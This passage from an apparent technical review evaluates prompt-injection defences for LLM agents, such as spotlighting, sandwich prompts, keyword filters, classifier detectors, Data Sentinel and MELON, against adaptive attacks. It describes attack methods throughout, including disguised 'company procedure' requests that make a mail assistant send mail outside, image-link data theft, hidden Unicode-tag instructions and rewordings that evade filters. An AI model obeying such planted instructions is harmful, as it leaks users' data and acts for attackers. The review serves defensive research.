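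Attackers in the game could see the model's replies but not the defence. They also saw attacks on their own accounts and copied the effective ones, so a trick could spread through the whole game within weeks. The dataset can't show how often each technique failed, because the researchers built their benchmarks from attacks that had already fooled at least two of three models. They nevertheless concluded that "prompting is not a sufficient safeguard."

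Nasr and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison that the game lacks. They tested spotlighting and the sandwich defence on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, first with the benchmark's stock attack template and then with their automated search. Each cell below gives the stock template's success rate, followed by the search's.

| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Sandwich defence |
|---|---|---|---|
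| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

In their main text, Nasr and colleagues summarise this as static attack success rates "as low as 1%" and adaptive rates above 95 per cent for both defences. The summary is accurate to within about a percentage point for three of the models, but it makes spotlighting's static performance look better than it was. The 1 per cent comes from Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, which had a rate of only 5 per cent with no added defence. On Gemini, spotlighting lowered the static rate from 30 to 28 per cent, a difference of one or two scenarios out of 80.

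GPT-5 Mini is an exception in the other direction, because the markers seem to have helped. The search broke 75 per cent of its scenarios without a defence and 47 per cent with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would raise the rate on this model too. They didn't test that, and results vary a lot between runs of the search, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

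Human attackers in the contest also got past these defences, with 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against the sandwich defence. These counts don't measure how hard the attacks were to find. The success rates are also difficult to interpret. A larger share of entries succeeded with spotlighting than without it on four of the six model configurations, and a smaller share on the other two. That could easily reflect who entered which challenge, and the contest tested each defence in only one scenario, so it would be rash to conclude that spotlighting makes a model weaker.

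Nasr and colleagues probably tested spotlighting in its weakest form. They describe the defence as special delimiter tokens, which matches AgentDojo's version. Their result is strong evidence against delimiting, but much weaker evidence about datamarking with random markers or about encoding on a current model.

There is some evidence that the prompts did not fail simply because they were badly worded. Nasr and colleagues tested two automated attacks on RPO, the defence that uses an optimisation program to find the best protective wording, and the attacks succeeded 98 and 96 per cent of the time. The comparison is not exact, because RPO is a defence against jailbreaking rather than prompt injection.

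### Attacks with access to the model

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, gave the attacker much more information. Their attacker has white-box access to the agent and knows the exact prompt, including the defence. They tested eight defences one at a time:

- three that change the prompt: a warning to ignore outside commands, quotation marks around the tool's response, and a sandwich
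- three detectors
- paraphrasing of the outside text
- fine-tuning on examples of injection

The basic attack adds a string of tokens, often gibberish, to the planted instruction. It uses gradients to find a string that makes the model likely to begin its next output by choosing the attacker's tool. The researchers adapted this method to each defence, for instance by also optimising the string to fool a detector.

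The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Half involved direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and half involved stealing data and sending it out. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences. When the same agents had no defence, ordinary injections succeeded in 56 per cent of cases on one model and 9 per cent on the other.

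Zhan and colleagues tested only Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, which are small and old, and they tested quotation marks and the sandwich defence only on Vicuna. Their attacks also used white-box access, which few attackers have to a commercial mail assistant. The study by Nasr and colleagues is more relevant to such products because its search used readable text and didn't require access to the model's internals.

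A good score against static attacks can partly reflect an agent that has stopped working. Before the adaptive attacks, the sandwich looked like the best of the three prompt changes, partly because it caused more invalid outputs, in which the agent repeated itself or failed to produce a usable tool call. These failures prevent the attack, but they also prevent the user's task, such as summarising mail. When the researchers counted only valid outputs, the sandwich still came out ahead, but by a smaller margin.

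Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind similarly found, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well against a fixed set of attacks. They also found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. This is a problem for prompt-based defences, which rely on the model following instructions. A model that reliably obeys the developer's rule about markers may also obey a well-written request inside them.

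### When the planted request looks like part of the job

The guides tend to describe an injection as an attempt to replace the user's task with another one. Against that kind of attack, markers and reminders make sense. But the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study often left the user's task alone and presented the malicious action as something the model had to do first. On the mail assistant, such an attack might go as follows:

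1. The employee asks for a summary of the latest messages.
2. The application wraps each message in markers and repeats the request at the end.
3. The attacker's message doesn't tell the model to drop the summary. It claims that company procedure requires some other step before anyone can summarise these messages, and the step involves sending mail to an outside address.
4. The model accepts the claim, sends the mail and then writes a perfectly good summary.

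The reminder in step 2 doesn't help, because it only emphasises the summary further, and the false step appears to be a way to complete the summary. The reminder might even help the attacker, although Nasr and colleagues don't report that.

The markers fail for a slightly different reason. They show the model where the claim came from, but the model has to use information from that source to write a summary. If a sender writes that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the summary should include the change. A statement about what procedure requires has the same grammatical form. To reject it, the model would need to work out that the claim is false, or that a stranger has no authority to set company procedure, and a marker doesn't provide either piece of information.

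The attacker does need some idea of what the user will ask, but for a mail assistant that isn't hard to guess. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user regularly asks for a summary of unread emails, and an attacker who knows this writes the attack to fit that request. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them, which suggests that attackers didn't need special tricks to get round the markers.

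Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, compares open and disguised attacks more directly, using 45 tasks with synthetic financial, legal and general documents. An open attack was a command to ignore the model's instructions. A disguised one presented the attacker's preferred conclusion in the document's own professional language, for example as extra commentary from an analyst.

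On Gemini 2.0 Flash, spotlighting cut the success rate of open attacks from 38.9 to 11.1 per cent, and the sandwich cut it to 17.8 per cent. Against disguised attacks, each defence lowered the rate from 21.1 to 20 per cent, a difference of one trial in 90. Pai attributes this to the fact that markers and reminders leave the meaning of the planted text intact. *PARSE* (2026) likewise calls spotlighting effective only against injections that are obvious from their form.

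Results on the other two models were mixed. With spotlighting, the success rate of disguised attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 14.4 to 6.7 per cent (from 13 successes to 6), a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku resisted every open attack even without a defence, so a test using only open attacks would have revealed no vulnerability. Spotlighting had no benefit on Llama 3.1 8B.

Pai's disguised attacks are closer to planted evidence than to the false procedures in Nasr and colleagues' study, and a person reading the same document might be fooled too. They come from a fixed set, so a persistent attacker might do better. But they show the same weakness in marking. A developer can tell the model not to follow instructions in the document, but this has no effect on a passage that doesn't look like an instruction.

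### Recognising an injection without escaping its influence

Even if the prompt works and the model notices the injection, the planted text can still change the answer, as Paeng (2026) found in *The Injection Paradox*. Paeng gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for recommendations. One of the four documents about Edifier, a lesser-known brand, contained a hidden instruction to recommend the brand's product.

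With the injection, GPT-4o-mini put the product among its top two choices in 40 per cent of trials, up from 17 per cent without it, which is roughly what an attacker would want. The injection had the opposite effect on two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 went from recommending the product in 54 per cent of trials to 8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 26 to 8 per cent. An attacker who understood this could plant an injection in a document about a competitor's product to make these models recommend it less often.

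Paeng then tried to restore the original behaviour of the two Claude models by changing the prompt, with 50 trials for each combination.

| Addition to the prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No injection, no addition | 54% | 26% |
| Injection, no addition | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Specific warning about injection | 20% | 6% |
| Specific warning and a list of objective criteria | 34% | 6% |
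| List of objective criteria only | 36% | 22% |
| Worked examples | 0% | 2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning with a verdict on each document | 4% | 0% |

None of the additions brought Opus back to its original rate. Paeng says the same of Sonnet, but the list of criteria brought Sonnet within four percentage points of its original rate, a gap of two trials out of 50 that could easily be chance. The list did not mention injection. It gave the model product features to base its decision on, such as battery life and price, and this helped more than telling the model what to ignore.

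Worked examples failed, although they had looked promising earlier. Hines and colleagues found that a few examples in the prompt brought attack success on GPT-3.5-Turbo below 5 per cent, but they distrusted the result because examples can only reflect attacks the developer already knows about.

In the last row of the table, Opus identified the injection in every trial, and in 96 per cent of them it also said it would disregard the manipulation and judge each product on its merits. But it then recommended the product only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent when it reasoned step by step about documents with no injection. A developer who checked only whether the model had spotted the attack would have missed this drop.

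This is one experiment, in Korean and on one kind of product, and Paeng tested the prompt additions only on the two Claude models. The harm was also unusual, because it came from the model's reaction to the attacker's instruction, which itself failed. But many mail assistants sort and rank messages, so one that recognises an injection planted in a supplier's email thread might quietly push the supplier's genuine messages down the list.

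### How much time the attacker loses

Deep and colleagues provide the best case for wording the prompt carefully. Their automated attacker extracted the entire system prompt from an undefended chatbot in nine rounds of ten attacks each. With defences in the prompt, the attacker took far longer to extract nearly all of it (a score of at least 0.9).

| Defence | Round | Attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
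| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 | 490 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Declared priority levels | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 2,770 |

Nasr and colleagues tested a sandwich that repeats the user's request, but the one in this study repeats the developer's security rules. It made the attacker send about thirty times as many attacks as the undefended chatbot did. Each figure seems to come from one campaign, so another run might rank the defences differently.

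A short test would have missed the eventual failure. In the first 25 rounds, only one of 250 attacks (0.4 per cent) on the sandwich defence caused a leak, and that leak was trivial. Over the full 277 rounds, the leak rate was 3.8 per cent and the worst leak scored 0.95. The defences also failed suddenly. For a long time the attacker got little more than occasional fragments of instructions, then obtained the secrets in a single round, so an operator waiting for leaks to become more serious would have had little warning.

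The attacker got past rules against revealing credentials by asking the chatbot to use them in a task, which the rules hadn't forbidden. It got past delimiters and priority levels by burying them under large amounts of plausible text. A developer could add a rule against each method, but by then the attack would already have worked.

Nasr and colleagues found almost no delay on most models. Their search needed a median of 13 queries to break an undefended scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 14 with either spotlighting or the sandwich. Deep and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model doesn't explain the difference, but the task probably does. A chatbot has no normal reason to print its credentials, and a rule can name exactly what the chatbot must keep secret. A mail assistant's job includes sending mail, so an attacker only needs to make one more message seem routine. The delay measured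 for a chatbot guarding a password is therefore a poor guide to the delay for an agent.

Delaying an attacker is worth more if someone notices the attempts in the meantime. Nearly 3,000 strange messages to one employee should attract attention, especially if the company keeps the kind of logs that David C recommends. The same number of attempts against a public chatbot might go unnoticed among ordinary traffic. In the scenarios that the search broke on GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting raised the median number of queries from 58 to 73.5, and a program could send that many without anybody noticing.

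These defences usually have little effect on how well a model does ordinary tasks. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, neither defence changed the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed by more than about one percentage point. On Llama 3.3 70B, however, spotlighting reduced that share from 57 to 39 per cent, and the search still succeeded in 99 per cent of the scenarios.

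## Does cleaning the input stop prompt injection?

Sanitisation uses ordinary code with fixed rules to remove, rewrite or reject suspicious text before it reaches the model, whereas markers and reminders rely on the model to handle that text correctly. Sanitisation works well against things a developer can define exactly, such as invisible characters, but badly against instructions, because an attacker can word an instruction in more ways than any list can cover.

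### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

The advice to clean the input comes from web security, where developers have long checked what visitors type. *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, a guide from the security company Trend Micro, tells developers to prevent prompt injection by "applying strict input validation and filtering". Course notes from Loyola Marymount University introduce the attack as similar to SQL injection.

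Suppose a website looks up customers by name. A careless programmer builds the database command by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor types, with quotation marks around the visitor's part. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early, and the database then reads the rest of the input as part of the command.

One fix is to *escape* the input, which means marking each special character so that the database treats it as ordinary text. This is a form of cleaning, and it can work because SQL is a formal language in which only a few known characters can end a piece of quoted text. Parameterised queries are safer:

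1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go.
2. The database parses the command and settles what it will do.
3. The program supplies the name separately, and the database treats it purely as a value.

By step 3 the database has finished interpreting the command, so it only searches for the text in the name field, even if that text is a complete hostile command. David C points out that this holds whatever the input contains. He compares this to ARM's Memory Tagging Extension, which labels memory by its purpose, with the processor enforcing the separation.

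A language model has no equivalent of step 2. Its task isn't fixed before it processes an email, and every token of the email can affect what it does next. Escaping doesn't transfer to language models either, because no character or word in English reliably marks the start of an instruction. "Send the invoice to Maria" could be an attack, a colleague's request or a line from last week's minutes.

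### OWASP's sample filter

OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists input validation and sanitisation first among its primary defences and supplies sample code. As of July 2026, the code's filter makes two checks. The first looks for four phrases, using regular expressions (search patterns) that allow small variations such as extra spaces. To catch scrambled spellings, which models can often read, the second compares every word in the message with *ignore*, *bypass*, *override*, *reveal*, *delete* and *system*. A word matches if it has the same length as one of these, the same first and last letters, and the same letters in between in any order.

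A correctly spelled word meets all those conditions. The filter therefore rejects "How do I delete a system file?" but accepts a question about deleting files from two systems, because "deleting" and "systems" are longer than "delete" and "system". An attacker can pass both checks by asking the model to disregard its earlier guidance without using any of the six words. One of the cheat sheet's own examples of a scrambled attack also passes both, because it spells "delete" as "delte", which is one letter short.

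The order of the steps causes another problem. The code shortens any run of four or more identical characters to one, but only after the filter has checked the message. The word "dellllete" therefore passes the filter and reaches the model as "delete".

The sample also sends some requests for human review, which it selects by counting suspicious words. "How do I reset the admin password on both systems?" scores enough points to need approval. The code doesn't check what action the model is about to take, so the mail assistant could send a message without anyone approving it.

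A more serious gap for that assistant is that the pipeline takes only a system prompt and the user's message, with no separate check on retrieved text. It filters the employee's harmless request for a summary but not the attacker's email. The cheat sheet does tell developers to remove common injection patterns from outside content and decode anything suspicious, but only in a short list without code. A developer could run the emails through the same filter, but the assistant would then reject any email containing the word "system".

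The cheat sheet includes a test that calculates a "security score", the share of 14 fixed attack strings that the pipeline blocks. The filter alone catches eight. The six it misses include an attack encoded in Base64, one with spaces between the letters and a plain question about the model's instructions. The list contains no harmless messages, so a filter that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

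Some of these faults are easy to repair. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a rule engine for applications that use this protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. The engine cleans the input by converting look-alike letters from other alphabets and decoding Base64 and several other encodings, and only then applies 93 regular expressions. To avoid blocking ordinary work, it also ignores weak warning signs in messages that contain words such as "debug", "fix" or "explain", but an attacker can add those words too.

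### How keyword rules perform on fixed tests

Four studies from 2026 measured rules of this kind. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the regular expressions in prompt-shield, the author's own open-source detector. The other three used rules mainly as a comparison for trained classifiers: *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026), *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) and *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026).

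| Study and test material | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Munirathinam, emails from the LLMail-Inject contest | 978 of 1,000 | None in the test |
| Munirathinam, deepset collection of mostly reworded attacks | 1 of 60 | 0 of 56 |
| Munirathinam, AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 11 of 97 |
| Rai, synthetic queries and documents | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Corll, examples in four languages | 14.1% | Rate not given; 99.2% of alarms were correct |
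| Shire and Kim, general test set | 3.5% | 0 |
| Shire and Kim, harmless prompts about security and AI | None in the test | 337 of 1,472 (22.9%) |

The results depend heavily on how closely the attacks resemble the phrases in the rules. Munirathinam attributes the high score on the contest emails to their many direct commands to override instructions, which prompt-shield's patterns target. The entrants adapted their emails to the contest's defences and had no reason to avoid those patterns. Replaying the emails against a different defence tests it only against static attacks, because the emails were not adapted to that defence.

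Munirathinam also ran the rules on 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks. The rules caught about 92 per cent of explicit overrides but only about 37 per cent of subtler injections, in which the planted text looked like an ordinary request. These subtler injections are closer to the false procedures that worked so well in Nasr and colleagues' study.

False alarms vary just as much. Shire and Kim's rules flagged nothing harmless in the general test set, but more than a fifth of the harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects. The researchers assembled those prompts to provoke mistakes, so most offices would see a lower rate, though a security team that discusses these subjects all day might not.

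Rai tested the rules on 120 pairs of texts. Each pair used the same sentence in two contexts, one where it was legitimate and one where it was an attack. For example, "Delete all previous output" is normal in a disk utility manual but hostile in a news article that an assistant has retrieved. The rules classified both texts correctly in only 17.5 per cent of the pairs. Trained classifiers can use more of the context, but they have problems of their own.

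These figures don't show how well the best rules could do. Shire and Kim describe theirs as a lower bound, and Rai and Corll were both promoting a different method. Corll's two percentages also can't both come from the stated test set of 248 attacks. Catching 14.1 per cent of them means catching 35, and a single false alarm would then lower the share of correct alarms to 97.2 per cent. But Munirathinam, who had good reason to want prompt-shield to do well, still found that its rules caught only one of the 60 deepset attacks.

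In a much larger study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in the Common Crawl web archive for 3,963 suspicious phrases. They got 27,860 matches, of which only 12,075 were injections. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. These results suggest that a keyword filter would rarely flag a random web page, but that more than half of its alarms would be false.

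Across this archive and two other sources, 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the injections the researchers confirmed. This suggests that many people who plant injections copy stock phrases, which a simple filter could catch. However, the researchers could only find injections that contained one of the phrases they searched for, so the figure probably overstates how repetitive real attacks are.

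### What happens when the attacker rewords the request

In Deep and colleagues' study, an automated attacker could respond to the defence. Their input sanitisation used regular expressions to catch common injection patterns and a classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen whatever got past them. It was the first defence to break. The attacker extracted nearly the entire system prompt by round 39, after 390 attacks, whereas the prompt-based defences lasted between 49 and 277 rounds.

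Without any defence, the chatbot revealed its full system prompt within the 25 rounds of the shorter test, so sanitisation slowed the attacker down. The difference between 39 and 49 rounds could easily be chance. But 39 rounds is a poor result for a defence that used an expensive model as well as rules.

An attacker may need to reword a request only slightly. In one example from the campaigns, a request for the "system prompt" failed, but a request for "prompt instructions" produced a fragment of it. The attacker kept the second wording and asked the chatbot to compare its instructions with a junior developer's. The reply scored 0.90 out of 1, close to full disclosure.

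Munirathinam tried to make rules more resistant to this with a method biologists use to find similar genetic sequences. The detector compares a message with about 80 attack templates and gives partial credit for synonyms. It raised the number of deepset attacks caught from 1 to 14 out of 60, but it also raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on a separate set of 339 harmless prompts.

Munirathinam then rewrote 20 attacks using synonyms that were missing from the detector's published list. The detector had caught 19 of the originals but caught none of the new versions. The experiment is small and measured only whether the detector raised an alarm, not whether a model would have followed the injected instructions. But it supports David C's objection to lists of bad phrases, and an attacker who had the source code could repeat it using a thesaurus.

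### Cleaning with a definite target

Rules are much more reliable when a developer can identify the unwanted material without interpreting it, and invisible characters are the clearest case. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of 128 "tag" characters that mirrors the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Almost no font displays them. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that several leading models read tag characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them.

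*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) shows how simple the conversion is. The letter R has the hexadecimal number 0052, and its invisible counterpart is E0052. A second scheme writes each character as eight binary digits, with one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1, so a 12-character instruction becomes 96 invisible characters.

An employee who opens an email containing either kind of hidden text sees nothing unusual. A few lines of code can delete every tag character, and an attacker can't get round this by rewording the message. The side effects are minor, though some companies would need a narrower rule because the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters and Persian spelling uses one of the zero-width characters. But the attacker can still write the same instruction in visible letters.

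Length limits can also stop attacks that rely on volume, like those in Deep and colleagues' campaigns that buried delimiters under plausible text, but they have no effect on a one-sentence instruction. OWASP's sample code cuts messages at 10,000 characters, while gateway code from Open Identity Platform (2026) checks whether the combined messages in a request exceed a set length. Cutting can also remove the end of a long contract without the user being notified, while leaving an injection at the top in place.

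Hidden text on web pages takes more work to remove. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of injections were in places that browsers never display, such as page comments, metadata and the headers sent with a page. Code can remove these easily. Other injections used styling to hide text, for example by matching its colour to the background, covering it with another element or making it tiny. To remove that text, an application has to work out what a visitor would see, which usually means loading the page in a browser.

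Stripping out the HTML tags and keeping the plain text is a common shortcut that can make matters worse, because it keeps the words inside hidden elements but removes the evidence that they were hidden. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages with injections, in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9 per cent of trials with plain text and 1.1 per cent of trials with HTML.

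That comparison is slightly unfair, because the HTML was often too long for the smaller models and about a fifth of those trials ended in errors. A better comparison is with a structured snapshot of the rendered page, which caused errors in only 3.5 per cent of trials. The models followed the injection in 1.1 per cent of the snapshot trials too. Developers who clean web pages should therefore remove the hidden text before discarding the markup, although this will not remove injections that visitors can see.

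The last kind of cleaning applies to the model's reply. Many applications display replies as formatted text with links and images, which gives an attacker a way to steal data from the mail assistant:

1. A hostile email persuades the model to include an image in its summary.
2. The image's web address points to the attacker's server and contains text copied from another message.
3. The employee's browser tries to load the image and so sends the text to the attacker, without a click.

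The cheat sheet warns about this attack and recommends sanitising replies before displaying them, but its sample code doesn't sanitise them. The output check looks for three patterns, such as an exposed API key, and for replies longer than 5,000 characters, so an ordinary image address passes.

An application can block this route by displaying replies as plain text or by loading images only from approved addresses. The check has to finish before anything reaches the screen, because a reply that appears word by word could load an image while the check is still running. Links are less dangerous because the employee has to click them, but a convincing summary may persuade someone to click. Cleaning the display has no effect on the assistant's send-mail tool, which an attacker can use to send the same text without an image or link.

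## Do moderation services and injection detectors stop it?

Fixed rules fail when an attacker rewords a request, so many guides also recommend a service that uses a trained model to classify text by its meaning. Moderation services don't check for prompt injection. Some injection detectors block most stock attacks, but attackers who adapt their methods usually get past most detectors.

### Harmful content and hostile instructions

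A moderation filter estimates whether a text is harmful. OpenAI's current guide to its moderation service lists 13 categories, which cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not prompt injection. In a note for developers, OpenAI reports how well the service recognises these categories on test data such as posts from a hate forum and a collection of toxic comments.

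Even a perfect moderation filter would let through a polite injected request to forward invoices, because nothing in it is hateful, violent or sexual. The same filter might flag a genuine complaint from a customer who describes an assault. OpenAI's moderation service can check the output of an agent's tools, so it may well scan a hostile email, but only for harmful content.

Vendors package moderation filters and injection detectors together, which makes them easy to confuse. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes one set of filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, and a separate filter for prompt injection and jailbreaking. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running models, includes "prompt attack" as one of its content filters. A developer who turns on "content filtering" in either product therefore has to check which filters are active.

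Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes a service for detecting attacks, but its five example scenarios are mostly about unsafe or offensive output, such as hate speech in marketing copy. None involves an attacker tricking an agent into sending mail or changing a file.

Injection detectors also cover different attacks. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage (attempts to extract the system prompt) as types of user prompt, so all three are direct attacks. Microsoft has one shield for user prompts and another for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. The mail assistant mainly needs the document shield.

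| Service | What it looks for | Does it cover indirect injection? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 13 categories of harmful content | No |
| Amazon Bedrock prompt-attack filter | Jailbreaks, injection and prompt leakage | Only if the developer submits outside text for checking |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Attacks in user prompts and in documents | Yes, with the document shield on |
| Google Model Armor | Harmful content and, separately, injection and jailbreaks | Yes, if the application submits the text |

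### How a detector decides

Most injection detectors are small classifiers. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard all build on BERT, a compact language model that Google released in 2018. They work in roughly the same way:

1. The developers collect harmless texts and known attacks, label them, and train the classifier to tell them apart.
2. An application submits a new text *x*, and the classifier returns a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1.
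3. The application flags the text if *s*(*x*) is at or above a threshold *t*.

Lowering the threshold *t* catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. If the classifier gives an attack a lower score than an ordinary business email, no threshold can catch the attack without also flagging the email.

Another option is to have a general-purpose model judge the input. AWS's *Prompt injection security* recommends this for agents on Bedrock, using a built-in prompt that asks a model whether the user's input is safe. Such a model can follow a more complicated policy than a small classifier can, but it is also a language model reading hostile text, and its judgements depend heavily on how its own instructions are worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried different prompts for a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the results ranged from 11 to 93 per cent.

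Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, also found a problem with how researchers usually test detectors. They often combine several datasets, train on part of the combined data and test on the rest. Since many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, a classifier can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. Harmless examples often come from the Enron emails, a public archive of company mail, so a classifier might learn that anything formatted like an office email is safe. If it were used to protect a mail assistant, it could then miss attacks sent by email.

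To measure the effect, Fomin trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. With the usual method on Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier had a 99.6 per cent chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless text. When Fomin tested it on each dataset after training only on the others, the figure fell to 91.2 per cent. A separate classifier identified a text's source dataset 96.6 per cent of the time.

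Fomin tested finished products as well as these experimental classifiers. Protect AI's detector caught only 8 per cent of indirect injections and flagged 4.2 per cent of harmless texts. Deepset's detector caught 99.8 per cent of attacks but also flagged 82.4 per cent of harmless texts, which would make a mail assistant unusable.

Detectors can also become less accurate when the subject matter changes. Shire and Kim wrote attacks in the vocabulary of several specialist fields, and a detector built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, caught only 43.5 per cent of those about computer code. With legal text, detection stayed nearly perfect but false alarms rose. Changes of format, such as wrapping a prompt in the structured data that tools return and agents routinely read, mainly increased false alarms.

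### Detectors against an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios they used for markers and reminders. The first three columns of figures are for agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last is for agents on GPT-5 Mini.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Stock template succeeded | Search succeeded | Search succeeded, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
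| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

In their main text, Nasr and colleagues report that the search's success rate on Gemini was above 90 per cent when the detector was Protect AI, PromptGuard or Model Armor, and 71 per cent when it was PIGuard, which they call "somewhat more resistant". The Protect AI figures are not quite comparable with the others, because the researchers left out some scenarios in which Protect AI mistook the data the attacker wanted to steal for an attack and removed it.

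The automated search could use each detector's confidence score to identify rewordings that brought an attack closer to passing. The people in the contest didn't have these scores, yet they produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors. On five of six model configurations, a larger share of entries succeeded with PromptGuard than without it. As with spotlighting, the difference may only reflect who entered which challenge, but nothing in the contest results suggests that the detector stopped many attacks.

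PromptGuard and Model Armor also did little against the stock template, a fixed attack that anyone can download with AgentDojo. On Gemini they lowered its success rate by only four and two percentage points respectively, or at most about three of 80 scenarios. PIGuard stopped the template completely, but with it running the agent finished only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks, down from 74 per cent. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such detectors would keep their extra resistance if tuned to a practical false alarm rate.

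The attacks that got through often resembled the false procedures that beat markers and reminders. One that got past Protect AI's detector was a note saying that, under a new company policy, anyone who rescheduled a meeting also had to delete a certain file. Many genuine office emails announce similar rules, so a detector strict enough to flag every such message would block a lot of normal mail.

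OpenAI has reached a similar view from attacks on its own products. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that "AI firewalling", in which a classifier sits between the agent and the outside world, does not usually catch fully developed attacks. The company compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email presented the theft of an employee's details as a routine follow-up to a meeting, and in testing the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

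### Detectors built around a secret

Some detectors look at what a text does to a model instead of classifying the text. Data Sentinel gives a separate detector model a small task that the attacker doesn't know about, and checks whether the text disrupts it. On the mail assistant, it would work as follows:

1. Before the assistant reads an email, the application passes it to the detector model.
2. The prompt tells the detector model to repeat a secret key once and ignore the text that follows, which is the email.
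3. If the reply contains the key, the application treats the email as safe. If not, it assumes that the email has changed the model's goal and flags it.

Data Sentinel's developers fine-tuned the detector model with a minimax objective, training it to minimise its errors against attacks chosen to maximise them. They reported that it caught almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues tested Data Sentinel with two simple jobs, judging the sentiment of a text and detecting spam. The application asked for one job, and the attacker tried to make the model do the other without disrupting the secret task. Their reinforcement-learning attack bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, and the model did the attacker's job with more than 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as it did with no defence.

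In one successful attack, the planted text described the job as spam detection and treated sentiment as a clue to whether a message was spam. This redefined the requested job without telling the model to abandon it, and the detector model still repeated its key. The attacker did not need to know the key, so a longer or more random one would not have helped.

At first, every attack on Data Sentinel failed, so a test that ended early would have found no successful attacks. Midway through training, the attacker found a few examples that partly worked and quickly refined them.

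MELON runs the agent itself a second time:

1. The agent handles the user's request normally, and MELON records its tool calls.
2. MELON gives the model the same tool outputs again, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise them.
3. If the second run produces any of the same tool calls, MELON infers that the instruction came from the outside text and flags it.

MELON depends on the injected instruction having the same effect in both runs. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B without knowledge of MELON, because it happened to find attacks that worked only alongside the user's real request. When they gave the attacker the MELON paper and code, the success rate rose to 95 per cent. The informed attacker soon learned to tell the model to ignore the malicious instructions if its task was to write a summary.

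That trick would be harder to use on a mail assistant whose users mostly ask for summaries, because the attacker would have to find another difference between the two runs. MELON also did fairly well against people who didn't know about it. In the contest's MELON scenario, the share of successful entries fell from 5.8 to 0.0 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent on the same model with extended reasoning. The share fell on five of the six configurations, though contestants still made 69 successful attacks.

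MELON's secrecy may not last long once its code is public. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used coding assistants such as Claude Code to attack Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, another published defence. The assistants read each defence's code, found its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks in ordinary language to get round them, so an attacker doesn't need a research team to study a published defence. Attack success rates rose by as much as 50 to 60 per cent.

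### When the attacker learns only whether an attack was blocked

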